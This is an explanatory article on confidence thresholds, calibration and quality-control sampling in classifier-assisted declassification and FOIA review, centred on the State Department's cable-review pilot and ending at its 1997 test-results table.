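# Confidence thresholds and quality-control sampling in automated government document review

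## What the review decides and how the work is divided

In document review, a government decides whether the public may see a record it holds. A reviewer checks the document against a set of rules and then releases it, withholds all or part of it, or passes it on for another step, often to a second agency with an interest in the contents. Some governments now give part of this work to a classifier, a program that learns from past decisions how to sort new documents. The classifier decides the documents it scores as clear-cut, and human reviewers decide the rest. People also check a random sample of the classifier's decisions, and data scientists retrain it where the reviewers disagree with it. The best-documented example is the US State Department's review of its diplomatic cables, the formal written messages between Washington and its embassies and consulates.

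Two legal duties create this work in the United States. The first is declassification. Information is classified if its unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for declassifying it. Under section 3.3, classified records of permanent historical value lose their classification on December 31 of the 25th year after their creation, "whether or not the records have been reviewed". An agency head can exempt specific information only on one of nine grounds, and only where its release "should clearly and demonstrably be expected to" cause the harm in question. The grounds include revealing a confidential human source, helping someone build weapons of mass destruction, and seriously harming relations with a foreign government.

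Much of what State protects falls under the foreign-relations ground. *ISOO Notice 2026-03*, which the oversight office issued in July 2026, lists the material that other agencies must still send to State regardless of age: information from State's confidential sources, references to members of royal families, certain observations by foreign officials, and certain nuclear and non-proliferation negotiations.

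The other duty comes from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), under which anyone can request records from a federal agency. The agency must disclose them unless one of the act's own nine exemptions applies. According to the US Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026), agencies decided 824,767 requests on their substance in fiscal year 2025. They released everything in 18.9% of these, part in 74.8% and nothing in 6.3%. The usual result is therefore a document with passages blacked out. About 61% of the exemptions cited concerned personal privacy. *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests*, by the State Department data scientists Stehle, Gersch and colleagues (2024), points out that cables seldom contain personal correspondence and so seldom need redaction. A single score for a whole document therefore suits a cable much better than it suits a typical FOIA file.

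When an agency falls behind on FOIA requests, the requested records stay closed, but classified records that it doesn't review in time lose their protection unless they qualify for a limited extension. An agency head can, for instance, postpone the date by up to five years for media that make review harder or more costly. Stehle and colleagues therefore describe failing to finish a year's cables by December as a national security risk.

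### The volume of records

Before 2023, State Department reviewers read the cables one at a time, and one year's cables took a year to review. Eric Stein, who was in charge of the department's records and declassification programs, told a federal advisory committee that someone sat at a computer and clicked "declassify" again and again, with an occasional cable that might need to stay classified (Office of Government Information Services, *FOIA Advisory Committee Meeting*, 2023).

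That was workable at the volumes of the 1990s. Jeffery Charlston, who runs the review program, wrote for the American Historical Association (2023) that it handled over 100,000 cables a year and would have to handle more than 650,000 a year by 2030. At the old pace, the 2030 batch alone would take more than five years. The 2030 figure involves little guesswork because the cables due for review that year date from 2005 and are already in the archive.

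Email is the larger problem. Gio Altamirano Rayo, then State's chief data scientist, told the same committee that the number of classified emails doubles every two years and reaches 12 million for 2018. Those emails come due for review in 2043. At one minute each, with no extra time for hard cases, reviewing them would take about a hundred people a full working year. Charlston said the program can review at most eight million pages a year, paper and electronic combined, or just over one terabyte of data. The Clinton Presidential Library holds roughly 4 terabytes of digital records, the George W. Bush Library 80 and the Obama Library 250. State would not have to review all of those records, but even a modest fraction would overwhelm the program.

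FOIA offices are under similar pressure. The US Department of Justice counted 1,707,197 requests in fiscal 2025, about 14% more than the year before, while the number of full-time staff handling them fell from 5,628 to 4,823. The backlog, meaning requests past their legal deadline, grew by 27% to 339,671.

Stein also argued for a classifier on the grounds that State declassified 98 to 99% of the cables it reviewed in a typical year. He asked why the department spent so much labor on documents that it nearly always released. The question is fair, but the high release rate can also be a reason for caution. If almost everything is releasable, the whole value of the review lies in finding the one or two documents in a hundred that are not, so a method that saves labor on the other 98 has to be judged by how it handles those one or two.

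### The path of one cable

In an invented example, a 1998 embassy cable marked Confidential reports on a trade dispute. Before anyone reviews it, data scientists train a classifier on older cables that reviewers have already labeled "declassify" or "exempt." The classifier then gives the new cable a prediction score from 0 to 1. A high score means that the cable resembles those that reviewers withheld, not that the program has understood the dispute. Charlston makes the same point about State's algorithm.

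Two thresholds determine what happens to a cable based on its score. Slides from the US Department of State's *Piloting Machine Learning for Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Requests* (2023) use 0.10 and 0.90 as illustrative values. With these thresholds, the classifier releases a cable that scores 0.05, withholds one that scores 0.97, and sends one that scores 0.55, in the middle band, to a queue for human review. Charlston found that State's middle band held mostly ambiguous material, on which even experts may disagree, along with cables that contained another agency's classified information.

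What people do next depends on the outcome:

- **Middle band.** A reviewer reads the cable and decides, much as before 2023.
- **Confident withholding.** In the review of the 1998 cables, reviewers checked every one of these, as Stehle and colleagues report.
- **Confident release.** The decision stands unless the cable happens to fall into the quality-control sample, in which case a reviewer reads it and agrees or disagrees.

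So the upper threshold spares nobody any reading in State's version. All the labor saved comes from below the lower one.

Suppose the classifier scored the trade cable 0.05, but a reviewer who sees it in the sample wants to withhold it. A senior reviewer may have to decide whether the reviewer or the classifier is right. The data scientists then add the human decision to the training material, retrain the classifier and score the cables again. A different cable that scored 0.55 may now score 0.06 and leave the queue, while one in the release zone that resembles the disputed cable may now score high enough to enter the queue.

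A confident release means only that State has no reason of its own to keep the cable classified. If the cable contains information from the CIA or the Defense Department, State must still refer it to them. Under the executive order, their claim lapses if they don't answer within one to three years, depending on which office made the referral. Agencies can agree to reduce the number of referrals. According to the Information Security Oversight Office's notice, from June 2026 other agencies no longer need to consult State about most Confidential information dated 2006 or earlier. Once a cable has cleared these steps, State can post it on its public website and send the record to the National Archives.

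The classifier had processed 450,000 cables by June 2024, according to the US Department of State's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). The presentation lists four jobs left to people by design: labeling training data, checking quality, reviewing cables the model classifies with low confidence, and noticing when the cables' topics shift over time.

Other tools leave every decision with a person. Engadget's *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents* reports that US Customs and Border Protection planned to have Google's AI tools recommend passages for redaction in FOIA requests, with staff reviewing the cases afterwards. Such a tool saves time only if its suggestions help people read faster. At State, reviewers never see most of the cables that the classifier releases, so the department has to rely on thresholds and samples to guard against errors that a second reviewer would catch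 elsewhere.

### Two errors with different consequences

The review can make two kinds of error. A wrongful release discloses a sensitive document, one that the rules, correctly applied, would withhold in whole or in part. A wrongful withholding keeps back a document that the public should have.

The executive order allows an agency to reclassify information after publication, but the agency head must personally approve this in writing, document by document, and the information must be recoverable without drawing undue attention to it. That last condition is close to impossible to meet for a cable that has been on a public website, where anyone could copy it. A quality-control check can therefore prevent a wrongful release only if it happens before the cable goes online. Later checks can only count the wrongful releases and help improve the next round of review.

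A wrongful withholding can in principle be reversed. Anyone may ask an agency to review a particular classified document and appeal a refusal to an interagency panel, and most exempted records lose their protection at 50 years. But the request has to describe the document well enough for the agency to find it, which few people can do for a document they have never seen. The error therefore tends to last because nobody complains about it. The harm falls on people outside the agency. Lauren Harper, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, argues that excessive secrecy and slow declassification keep the public and lawmakers from seeing whether government conduct is lawful, effective or financially responsible.

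A classifier can also learn this second error from the people who trained it. Abigail Kunkler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, says in FedScoop's *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing* that agencies already tend to redact too much in FOIA responses, and that a tool that learns from their past responses will do the same.

At State, people check every cable the classifier confidently withholds but only a sample of those it confidently releases, even though a wrongful withholding can be corrected later and a wrongful release can't. This is mostly because there are far more releases to check. In the 1998 review, the classifier confidently withheld about 1% of the cables and confidently released 60%, so checking every withholding took little work, while checking every release would have taken up most of the time the classifier saved. Protection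 against wrongful release therefore has to come mainly from a strict lower threshold.

### Four rates and how they fit together

Judging such a system requires four quantities. The *base rate* is the share of documents in the collection that are sensitive. *Coverage* is the share of all documents that the classifier confidently releases or withholds. The *release error rate* is the share of confidently released documents that are sensitive. The *miss rate* is the share of all sensitive documents in the collection that the classifier confidently releases.

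An invented collection of 1,000 documents shows how they relate. The column totals roughly follow the proportions in the State Department's 1998 review, but the split between sensitive and other documents is made up.

| | Confident release | Middle band | Confident withholding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 6 | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Not sensitive | 594 | 384 | 2 | 980 |
| Total | 600 | 390 | 10 | 1,000 |

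The base rate here is 20 in 1,000, or 2%, and coverage is 610 in 1,000, or 61%. The classifier releases 600 documents, of which 6 are sensitive, so the release error rate is 1%, and an official could truthfully announce that 99% of the releases were correct. But the collection held only 20 sensitive documents, so the miss rate is 6 in 20, or 30%.

Both percentages describe the same six documents. They differ because one divides by 600 and the other by 20, and a short formula connects them:

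miss rate = release error rate × share of all documents confidently released ÷ base rate

With the numbers above, the miss rate is 0.01 × 0.60 ÷ 0.02 = 0.30, or 30%. Because the base rate is the denominator, the same release error rate produces a higher miss rate when sensitive documents are rarer. With a release error rate of 1% and a released share of 60%, the miss rate is 6% if 10% of the collection is sensitive, and 60% if only 1% is.

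Declassification falls at the risky end of that range, because few documents need protection. Stein's figure of 98 to 99% declassified implies a base rate of 1 to 2%, and reviewers had exempted 3.47% of the 1997 cables on which State tested its classifier. (The department's slides call these cables "truly exempt", but the label is based on reviewers' decisions, which can be wrong.) At such base rates, even a very crude method can score well. Releasing all 1,000 documents in the table unread would give a release error rate of 2%, but a miss rate of 100%. The classifier's release error rate of 1% is better, but by much less than "99% correct" suggests.

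The miss rate as defined here counts only the sensitive documents that the classifier confidently releases. Reviewers may also let sensitive documents through from the middle band, so the share of sensitive documents that reaches the public can be higher.

At the scale State expects for 2030, a batch of 650,000 cables with the same 2% base rate would contain 13,000 sensitive ones. If the classifier again confidently released 60% of the batch with a release error rate of 1%, 390,000 cables would skip individual human review, apart from the sample, and 3,900 of them would be sensitive. The harm would depend on what those cables contain, which neither error rate reflects, since a stale remark about a trade minister and the name of a living source each count as one error.

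## How a classifier turns a document into a score

Data scientists train the program that scores State's cables on past review decisions rather than writing the exemption rules into it. A training procedure adjusts the program until its output matches those decisions, including the mistaken ones, as closely as it can. According to Charlston's article for the American Historical Association, the data scientists trained the program on cables from 1995 and 1996, which reviewers had processed in 2020 and 2021. They then tested it on the 1997 cables, which reviewers had processed in 2022. The separate test year matters because a program can match its training examples by relying on coincidences in them, such as the name of an officer who happened to sign several exempt cables. Testing on a later year also resembles actual use, in which the classifier scores cables newer than the ones it was trained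 on.

Each training cable has a single label, and the classifier likewise passes or fails the whole cable. A ten-paragraph cable with one sentence that names a source gets the same label as a cable that is sensitive throughout, and the label doesn't show which sentence was the reason. Training can identify the relevant words only through repetition, by giving weight to those that appear often in exempt cables and seldom in others.

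### From text to numbers

A classifier does arithmetic, so the text first has to become a list of numbers, called features. The simplest method is to count words. Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, used this method on nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s. They treated place names such as "New York" as single items, dropped very common words and counted the rest. They also used each cable's sender and recipient, its subject line, the responsible office, and the keywords and subject tags that the department had assigned. That made 40,700 possible features per cable.

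The words of the message were the most useful of these. A classifier using only the sender and recipient found 95% of the cables marked above "unclassified", but a third of the cables it flagged were false alarms. With all the features and a weighted combination of seven classifiers, Souza and colleagues found 90% of the classified cables with under 11% false positives. Their program predicted the marking an official chose when sending the cable, not whether the cable still needs protection 25 years later.

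Word counts don't record word order or the similarity in meaning between "envoy" and "ambassador". Many newer classifiers use embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of several hundred or more numbers that a language model computes from a passage, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A classifier trained on embeddings can connect a new cable to an old one that makes the same point in other words. However, nobody can say what any single number in an embedding stands for, while the meaning of a word count is obvious.

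### From numbers to a score

Logistic regression, one of the oldest classifiers and still a common one, has a weight for each feature. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Here each x is a feature, such as the number of times a word occurs, each w is the weight of that feature, and b is a constant. A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a sum of 3 gives 0.95, and a sum of −3 gives 0.05. Training starts with arbitrary weights and gradually changes them so that exempt documents score closer to 1 and declassified ones closer to 0.

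*Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (Baron, Sayed and Oard, 2021) lists some of the weights from such a classifier. It was trained to find passages covered by the deliberative process privilege, the part of FOIA's Exemption 5 that protects advice and debate that come before a decision. The words "option", "idea" and "think" raised the score, which makes sense for a classifier that looks for advice. But "vouchers" also raised it and "radiation" lowered it, probably because the training papers included a file on school vouchers and another on radiation experiments. Baron, a lawyer with long experience of FOIA, had listed twelve keywords beforehand that he thought would indicate privileged passages, but only "option" was also among the classifier's twenty strongest words.

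### Calibration

A score of 0.10 represents a 10% chance that the document is sensitive only if the classifier is calibrated. When a classifier is calibrated, about 10% of the documents it scores at 0.10 are sensitive, about 30% of those at 0.30, and so on. The formula above does not guarantee calibration.

A reliability diagram shows how closely a classifier's scores match the actual share of exempt documents. An analyst takes documents that reviewers have already decided and that were not used in training, and sorts them by score into bins, typically ten of equal width. For each bin, the analyst plots the average score on the horizontal axis and the share of documents that reviewers exempted on the vertical axis. If the classifier is calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. Suppose 200 test cables score between 0.4 and 0.5, averaging 0.45, and reviewers exempted 10 of them. The point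 for that bin lies at 0.45 across and 0.05 up, so the scores there are far too high.

Expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap across the bins, weighted by each bin's share of the documents. The bin above has a gap of 0.40 and holds a tenth of the cables, so it contributes 0.04.

Both tools can mislead when sensitive documents are rare. With ten equal-width bins, most cables land in the lowest one, so a single point represents all scores from 0 to 0.10. State's classifier releases cables in that range without individual review. A low calibration error also doesn't prove that a classifier is useful. In a collection where 2% of documents are sensitive, a program that gave every document a score of 0.02 would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't separate sensitive documents from the rest.

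### How resampling inflates the scores

Fewer than 5% of State's cables are exempt, and a classifier trained on such an unbalanced collection may learn to label everything releasable. State's data scientists therefore used under-sampling, which discards some of the common examples, and over-sampling, which repeats or adds rare ones. Both methods give the training set a larger share of exempt cables than the real collection has. State had reason to expect its scores to run high, because the classifier learns how common exempt cables are from the training set.

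Suppose 105 cables look alike to the classifier, of which 5 are exempt and 100 are declassified. The true chance that such a cable is exempt is 5 in 105, or 4.8%. If the training set keeps all the exempt cables but only 5% of the declassified ones, it contains five of each. The classifier then learns that half of such cables are exempt, which is true of the training set, and will give the next one a score of 0.5.

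Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, derive the general relation from Bayes' rule. If p is the true probability and β is the share of common-class examples kept, the score s after under-sampling is

s = p ÷ (p + β(1 − p))

and solving this for p gives the correction:

p = βs ÷ (βs − s + 1)

With β = 0.05 and s = 0.5, the correction gives 0.025 ÷ 0.525, or about 0.048, as in the example. The correction multiplies the odds by β. Repeating every exempt cable 20 times would distort the odds by the same factor of 20, so a team that uses both methods has to correct for both.

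| Score after resampling, β = 0.05 | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 0.50 | 0.048 |
| 0.90 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 0.83 |

In this example, a release threshold of 0.10 would be much stricter than it looks, while most documents scoring just above a withholding threshold of 0.90 would be releasable. The inflated scores therefore make wrongful release less likely and unnecessary withholding more likely. The danger is in correcting the scores without also adjusting the release threshold. If it stayed at 0.10, every document with an original score of up to 0.69 would be released.

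The correction never changes the order of the documents, because a higher score always maps to a higher probability. A team that picks its thresholds by counting errors on test documents can therefore use inflated scores, as long as it doesn't read them as probabilities. This also casts doubt on whether resampling is worthwhile. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of research on resampling, describes a project that built 1,566 medical prediction models from four health databases. Over- and under-sampling generally did not make the models better at ranking patients, and led them to overstate the risks. According to the review, moving the threshold has the same effect on decisions and leaves the probabilities intact.

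Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured how resampling affects calibration on five public datasets of tables rather than text. The average calibration error was 0.052 without resampling, 0.064 with random over-sampling and 0.186 with random under-sampling. On the most imbalanced dataset, with 70 common cases for each rare one, under-sampling raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes most of that increase to the size of the remaining training set, about 50 examples, because a second model trained on equally few examples did just as badly. But the second training set was also balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of balancing. State has far more cables to train on, so 0.395 is probably a poor estimate of the error it would see.

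### Repairing the scores

The formula needs no extra data, but it assumes that the classifier has learned its resampled training set perfectly. The alternative is to fit a second, very small model that converts scores into probabilities, using documents whose correct labels are known. These documents must not have been used to train the classifier, and they must include sensitive documents in their natural proportion, or the corrected scores will again be inflated.

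Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve with only two adjustable numbers, a and c:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + c·s

Because it estimates so little, it can work with few examples, but it goes wrong if the true relation has another shape. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, prove that this happens in a case where one would least expect it. If a classifier has learned its under-sampled data perfectly, the true relation is

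log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = log β + log(s ÷ (1 − s))

and no choice of a and c makes a straight line in s equal to that curve. The cure is to feed the log-odds of the score into Platt scaling instead of the score itself, after which a = log β and c = 1 give an exact fit. Plain Platt scaling does suit a classifier that pushes its scores toward 0.5 in a particular S-shaped way. Since nobody knows in advance what kind of error a classifier makes, Phelps and colleagues recommend a version that combines the log-odds with a more flexible curve.

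Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It goes through the documents in order of score, and wherever a higher-scoring group has a smaller share of exempt documents than the group below it, it merges the two and gives both the average. The resulting step function can follow almost any shape, but it needs more data, and its lowest step can be unreliable. If none of the 500 lowest-scoring test cables is exempt, isotonic regression gives them all a probability of exactly zero, although a true rate of half a percent could produce the same result.

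In Liu's experiments, Platt scaling reduced the calibration error from 0.061 to 0.021 and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.025, with almost no loss in ranking ability. Liu tested both methods only after applying SMOTE, a form of over-sampling that creates new examples of the rare class by blending existing ones, so the figures don't show how well either method would reduce the much larger calibration error caused by under-sampling.

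### Getting a confidence from a language model

A large language model can also sort documents, without training on an agency's past decisions. A user describes the exemption in a prompt and asks whether a document falls under it. The model answers in text, but a system with thresholds needs a number, and there are three usual ways to get one.

The most direct way to get a score from a language model is to read its token probabilities. The model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. If it gives "exempt" 0.6 and "declassify" 0.2 at the point where the answer begins, the score for "exempt" is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. Another way is to ask the model how sure it is. The "80%" it writes is generated text like the rest of the answer, and *ConfTuner* (2025) notes that models aren't explicitly trained to make such statements accurate. The third way is to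 ask the same question 20 times, with some randomness in the wording of the answers, and use the share that come out "exempt". This suits commercial services that don't reveal token probabilities, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) explains, but a model can give the same wrong answer all 20 times.

Recent test results are poor for all three. The tests used general question-answering rather than document review, and most covered small models that an agency could run on its own machines.

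- *Token probabilities.* *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested a model with 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice science questions. The calibration error was between 0.32 and 0.58, depending on how the probabilities were combined. That is an average gap of 32 to 58 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.
- *Stated confidence.* Models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026).
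- *Repeated sampling.* *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) used a hybrid that takes the most common answer and averages the confidence stated with it. The error was 17.6 points on questions like those in its retraining data and 30.5 on other kinds. Retraining brought these down to 9.7 and 18.2.

These figures don't establish which method is best, because the models and questions differ. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the ranking can flip depending on how the comparison is set up, even when the answers are identical. An agency would have to measure calibration on its own reviewed documents, with the prompt and method it plans to use.

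A method with poorly calibrated scores can still be usable, because Platt scaling or isotonic regression can correct scores that are wrong but in the right order. Stated confidence has a worse problem, which is that many documents can get the same score. If nine in ten get the same near-maximum figure, recalibration can't separate them, and a threshold will either let nearly all the documents through or stop nearly all of them.

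### Two tests on the deliberative process privilege

Researchers have tested both word-count classifiers and language models on the same set of White House papers. Baron and colleagues assembled the set from the Clinton Presidential Library's files of Elena Kagan and Cynthia Rice, who both worked on domestic policy. Baron marked about 2,700 paragraphs as privileged or not. A second lawyer independently marked 447 of them and disagreed with him on 75.

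When the training and test paragraphs came from the same person's files, the best classifiers reached an F1 score of about 70 out of 100. F1 combines recall, the share of privileged passages that the classifier finds, with precision, the share of flagged passages that are privileged. A keyword list scored 40 to 45. Marking every paragraph as privileged scored 49 on Kagan's papers and 39 on Rice's.

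Larooij and Graus (2026), in *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, returned to these papers with language models. They used 4,502 sentences that another team had relabeled one by one, 29% of them deliberative. They focused on Qwen3.5 9B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card, because an agency often can't send unreviewed documents to an outside company. They compared it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and tried eight ways of prompting each. Some prompts included five solved examples, chosen from sentences the model had earlier got wrong. Others made the model reason in steps or had a second and third copy of the model check the first.

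| Method | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, an older language model trained on the labels | 0.730 | 0.710 | 0.714 |
| Qwen, plain question | 0.708 | 0.458 | 0.493 |
| Qwen, reasoning steps and solved examples | 0.542 | 0.800 | 0.731 |
| Qwen, three copies voting | 0.769 | 0.400 | 0.442 |
| Gemini, plain question | 0.554 | 0.808 | 0.740 |

F2 is a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall, because missing a sensitive sentence is considered worse than flagging a harmless one. The best Qwen prompt has a higher F2 score than BERT and nearly equals Gemini. It found roughly 115 more of the 1,291 deliberative sentences than BERT did, but it also wrongly flagged about 530 more sentences. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed sentence does compared with the reviewer time spent checking false flags.

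The comparison has flaws that bias the results in opposite directions. BERT's training and test sentences came from the same pool, often from the same documents, which gives it an advantage, whereas Qwen's solved examples always came from a different batch of papers. However, the papers and their labels are public, so either language model's own training data may have included them.

Having a second copy of the model check the answers made the results worse. In a sample of cases where Qwen's first and second answers differed and the third matched the second, the checks removed 611 false alarms but also 476 sentences that the first answer had correctly flagged. They caught only 129 that the first answer had missed.

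The study's models answered only 0 or 1, so no threshold could set aside a middle band for reviewers, and the results don't show whether the wrong answers were also the uncertain ones. Deliberative sentences were also about ten times as common in the study's data as exempt documents were in State's cables. If Qwen's best prompt kept the same error rates in a collection where 3% of the items were sensitive, only about one flag in twelve would be correct.

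### Documents unlike any in the training set

The formula for the score adds up weights, and the sum has no upper limit. Stehle and colleagues explain a high score as resemblance to the exempted cables, which is a useful shorthand, but the formula doesn't measure similarity. Suppose the name of a city carried a high weight because most training cables that mentioned it dealt with secret talks held there. A later cable about a trade fair in the same city, naming it fifteen times, could score 0.99 even though no training cable resembled it. The score gets more extreme as a document moves further in the direction of the exempt examples, even into regions where there were no examples.

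A low score can be wrong for the opposite reason. A word that never appeared in training has no weight, so a cable on a new subject may contain little that the classifier can use. The cable's score then depends mostly on the constant b, which tends to be low if the classifier was trained on a collection where exempt cables are rare. The middle band doesn't reliably catch such cases, because it collects documents with conflicting features, and an unfamiliar document may have hardly any features that carry weight.

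Baron and colleagues' experiments show how much this can lower a classifier's performance. When they trained on Kagan's files and tested on Rice's, the classifiers' F1 fell from about 70 to between 53 and 57. When they trained on Rice's and tested on Kagan's, it fell to between 51 and 54, barely above the 49 for flagging everything. They also held back one subject at a time and trained on all the others. For most subjects, at least one classifier still beat flagging everything, but on the 699 paragraphs about drug policy, logistic regression scored 25 and flagging everything scored 52.

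Checking calibration on past documents does not ensure that it will hold for new ones. Scores that match the frequency of sensitive documents in the 1997 cables may not match it in a year with different crises. Unfamiliar cases can also look familiar. Souza and colleagues give the example of a routine travel booking or visa application for someone on a sensitive mission. It has the same wording as thousands of harmless cables, and nothing in the text shows why it is sensitive.

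State's team tried to reduce the problem by having reviewers read a sample of the 1998 cables before the classifier scored them. Data scientists then retrained the classifier on the results to cover new topics and current concerns. This helps with subjects common enough to turn up in a sample. But a subject that appears in only a handful of cables will probably be missing from the sample, and the classifier will score those cables as if they were about something else.

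## Where to set the thresholds

The two thresholds determine how many documents skip human review and how many errors the agency accepts in return. If the agency raises the lower threshold, reviewers have less to read, but the classifier releases more documents, including more sensitive ones. The US Department of State's slides describe the choice as a balance between risk, measured as accuracy, and reward, measured as labor saved. To strike that balance, an agency has to decide how much reading is worth doing to prevent one wrongful release. Even if it never discusses this, its threshold implies a number that anyone can work out.

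### The cost rule

The method goes back to C. K. Chow, who studied machines that recognize written characters. When such a machine can't distinguish an O from a Q, it can guess or reject the character and leave it to someone else. Chow described the best rule for rejecting in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). As *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* restates it, the machine should reject whenever the expected loss from guessing is greater than the loss from rejecting.

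In document review, rejecting means sending the document to a human reviewer. If p is the probability that a document is sensitive, the agency has three options:

- Releasing it unread has an expected cost of p × the cost of a wrongful release.
- Withholding it unread has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a wrongful withholding.
- Reviewing it costs one review.

The agency should take the cheapest. Releasing is cheaper than reviewing when p × the cost of a wrongful release is below the cost of one review. Dividing both sides by the cost of a wrongful release gives the lower threshold, and the same step for withholding gives the upper one:

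lower threshold = cost of one review ÷ cost of a wrongful release

upper threshold = 1 − (cost of one review ÷ cost of a wrongful withholding)

The State Department tested its classifier with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.90. Under the cost rule, those values are right if a wrongful release is as bad as 100 reviews and a wrongful withholding is as bad as 10. The slide explaining the method gives the lower threshold as 0.10 in its drawing and 0.05 in its text, which would be right if a wrongful release were only as bad as 10 or 20 reviews, respectively.

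A threshold of 0.01 implies that one wrongful release is as bad as the time lost to 100 reviews. At five minutes per review, that is a little over eight hours, or about one reviewer's working day. This may be about right for a stale remark about a trade minister, but it is hard to defend for the name of a living source. If the agency judged a wrongful release to be as bad as the time lost to 10,000 reviews, it would need a threshold of 0.0001. To confirm with 95% confidence that the documents below that threshold were that safe, it would need about 30,000 labeled ones, none of them sensitive.

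In the simplest version of Chow's rule, both errors cost the same. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) expresses this with a single number c, the cost of a rejection as a fraction of the cost of an error. The thresholds are then c and 1 − c, so a lower threshold of 0.01 would go with an upper threshold of 0.99. If each error has its own cost, the two thresholds can move independently. A middle band exists only if the lower threshold is below the upper one, so if reviews are expensive enough relative to both errors, the rule sends nothing to reviewers.

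Oard, Vinjumur and Sebastiani (2017), in *When is it Rational to Review for Privilege?*, applied the same reasoning to lawsuits. In the United States, each side must hand over relevant documents but may withhold privileged ones, such as confidential advice from a lawyer. Their method ranks documents by the expected cost of letting the classifier decide, and lawyers read down the list until that cost drops below the cost of a review. In their example, a review costs $5 and six documents have expected costs of $50, $32, $11, $6, $4 and $1, so lawyers read the first four.

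Oard and colleagues also illustrate one way to set the prices. They imagine lawyers who think that disclosing one privileged document carries a 2% chance of a $100,000 settlement. A disclosure then costs $2,000 on average, and if each review costs $5, the lower threshold is 0.0025. A government can't look up a settlement value for damaged relations with an ally, so its price depends more on judgment. Oard and colleagues suggest rerunning the calculation with different prices to see whether the decision changes, and reviewing slightly more documents than the result requires.

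This kind of calculation can also go wrong when the documents being sought are rare. In the paper's opening example, lawyers reviewing 50,000 documents find 99% of the privileged ones, and a classifier finds 80%. The paper counts 500 misses for the lawyers and 10,000 for the classifier, which is correct only if all 50,000 documents are privileged. If 2% are, the lawyers miss 10 and the classifier misses 200. The $250,000 manual review then prevents 190 more disclosures than the classifier would, instead of 9,500 more, at about $1,300 each instead of $26.

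### What the rule takes for granted

Chow's rule treats the score as a true probability. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns that the rule is not appropriate when a program has estimated its scores from data, as every document classifier does. However, the scores only have to be right near the thresholds. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that with a cut-off of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. But calibration is hardest to check near a lower threshold of 0.01, where sensitive documents are scarcest.

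A team can avoid the problem by testing many possible thresholds on documents that reviewers have already decided. For each threshold, it counts the errors and reviews that would have resulted and adds up their cost. It then chooses the threshold with the lowest total cost, whatever its nominal score.

The simple rule also assumes that reviewers never err. Oard and colleagues relax this assumption by counting reviewers' mistakes as well as their labor, and the effect can be large. Suppose, using invented rates, that reviewers miss 20% of the sensitive documents they read and wrongly withhold 2% of the others. If a wrongful release still counts as much as 100 reviews and a wrongful withholding as much as 10, the lower threshold rises from 0.010 to 0.015, because each review now prevents fewer errors.

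The upper threshold falls much further, from 0.90 to about 0.30. If a document has a 30% chance of being sensitive, withholding it unread has an expected cost of 0.7 × 10, or 7 reviews. Reviewing it has an expected cost of 7.14 reviews: 1 for the labor, 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 6 for the chance that the reviewer releases a sensitive document, and 0.14 for the chance of a needless withholding. Withholding the document unread therefore has the lower expected cost, even though the document is probably releasable. Any agency that assigns a very high cost to wrongful release and accounts for reviewers' misses will get this result, so it needs a separate limit on wrongful withholding if it wants to keep its archives open.

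Finally, the rule treats every wrongful release as equally harmful. An agency could set a stricter threshold for subjects where mistakes do more harm, but it would have to identify those documents before anyone had read them.

*Jointly Minimizing the Expected Costs of Review for Responsiveness and Privilege* (Oard, Sebastiani and Vinjumur, 2018) extended the method to two rounds of review, in which junior lawyers check for relevance and more expensive senior lawyers check for privilege. In a simulation, the method cost substantially less in total than the alternatives tested. The simulation used topic categories from a standard test collection as stand-ins for relevance and privilege, so it supports the logic of the method but provides little evidence about how well a classifier recognizes real secrets.

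### State's test on the 1997 cables

State's data scientists tested the thresholds on 78,023 cables from 1997 that reviewers had all decided by hand, which let the team compare each of the model's confident decisions with a human one. The test counted any disagreement with the reviewer as an "error." Stein told the advisory committee that the team had assumed the earlier human reviews used for training were perfect, which he called a risk "because nothing's perfect" (Office of Government Information Services).

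The slide gives the number of cables in each group, the number of confident decisions that were wrong, and the share of all cables that were exempt (3.47%, or about 2,707). It leaves out the contents of the middle band, which can be found by subtraction. The figures marked "about" in this table come from that arithmetic.

| Reviewers' decision | Classifier released | Middle band | Classifier withheld | Total |
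|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | 346 | about 1,642 | 719 | about 2,707 |
| Declassified | 48,361 | about 26,791 | 164 | about 75,316 |
| Total | 48,707 | 28,433 | 883 | 78,023 |
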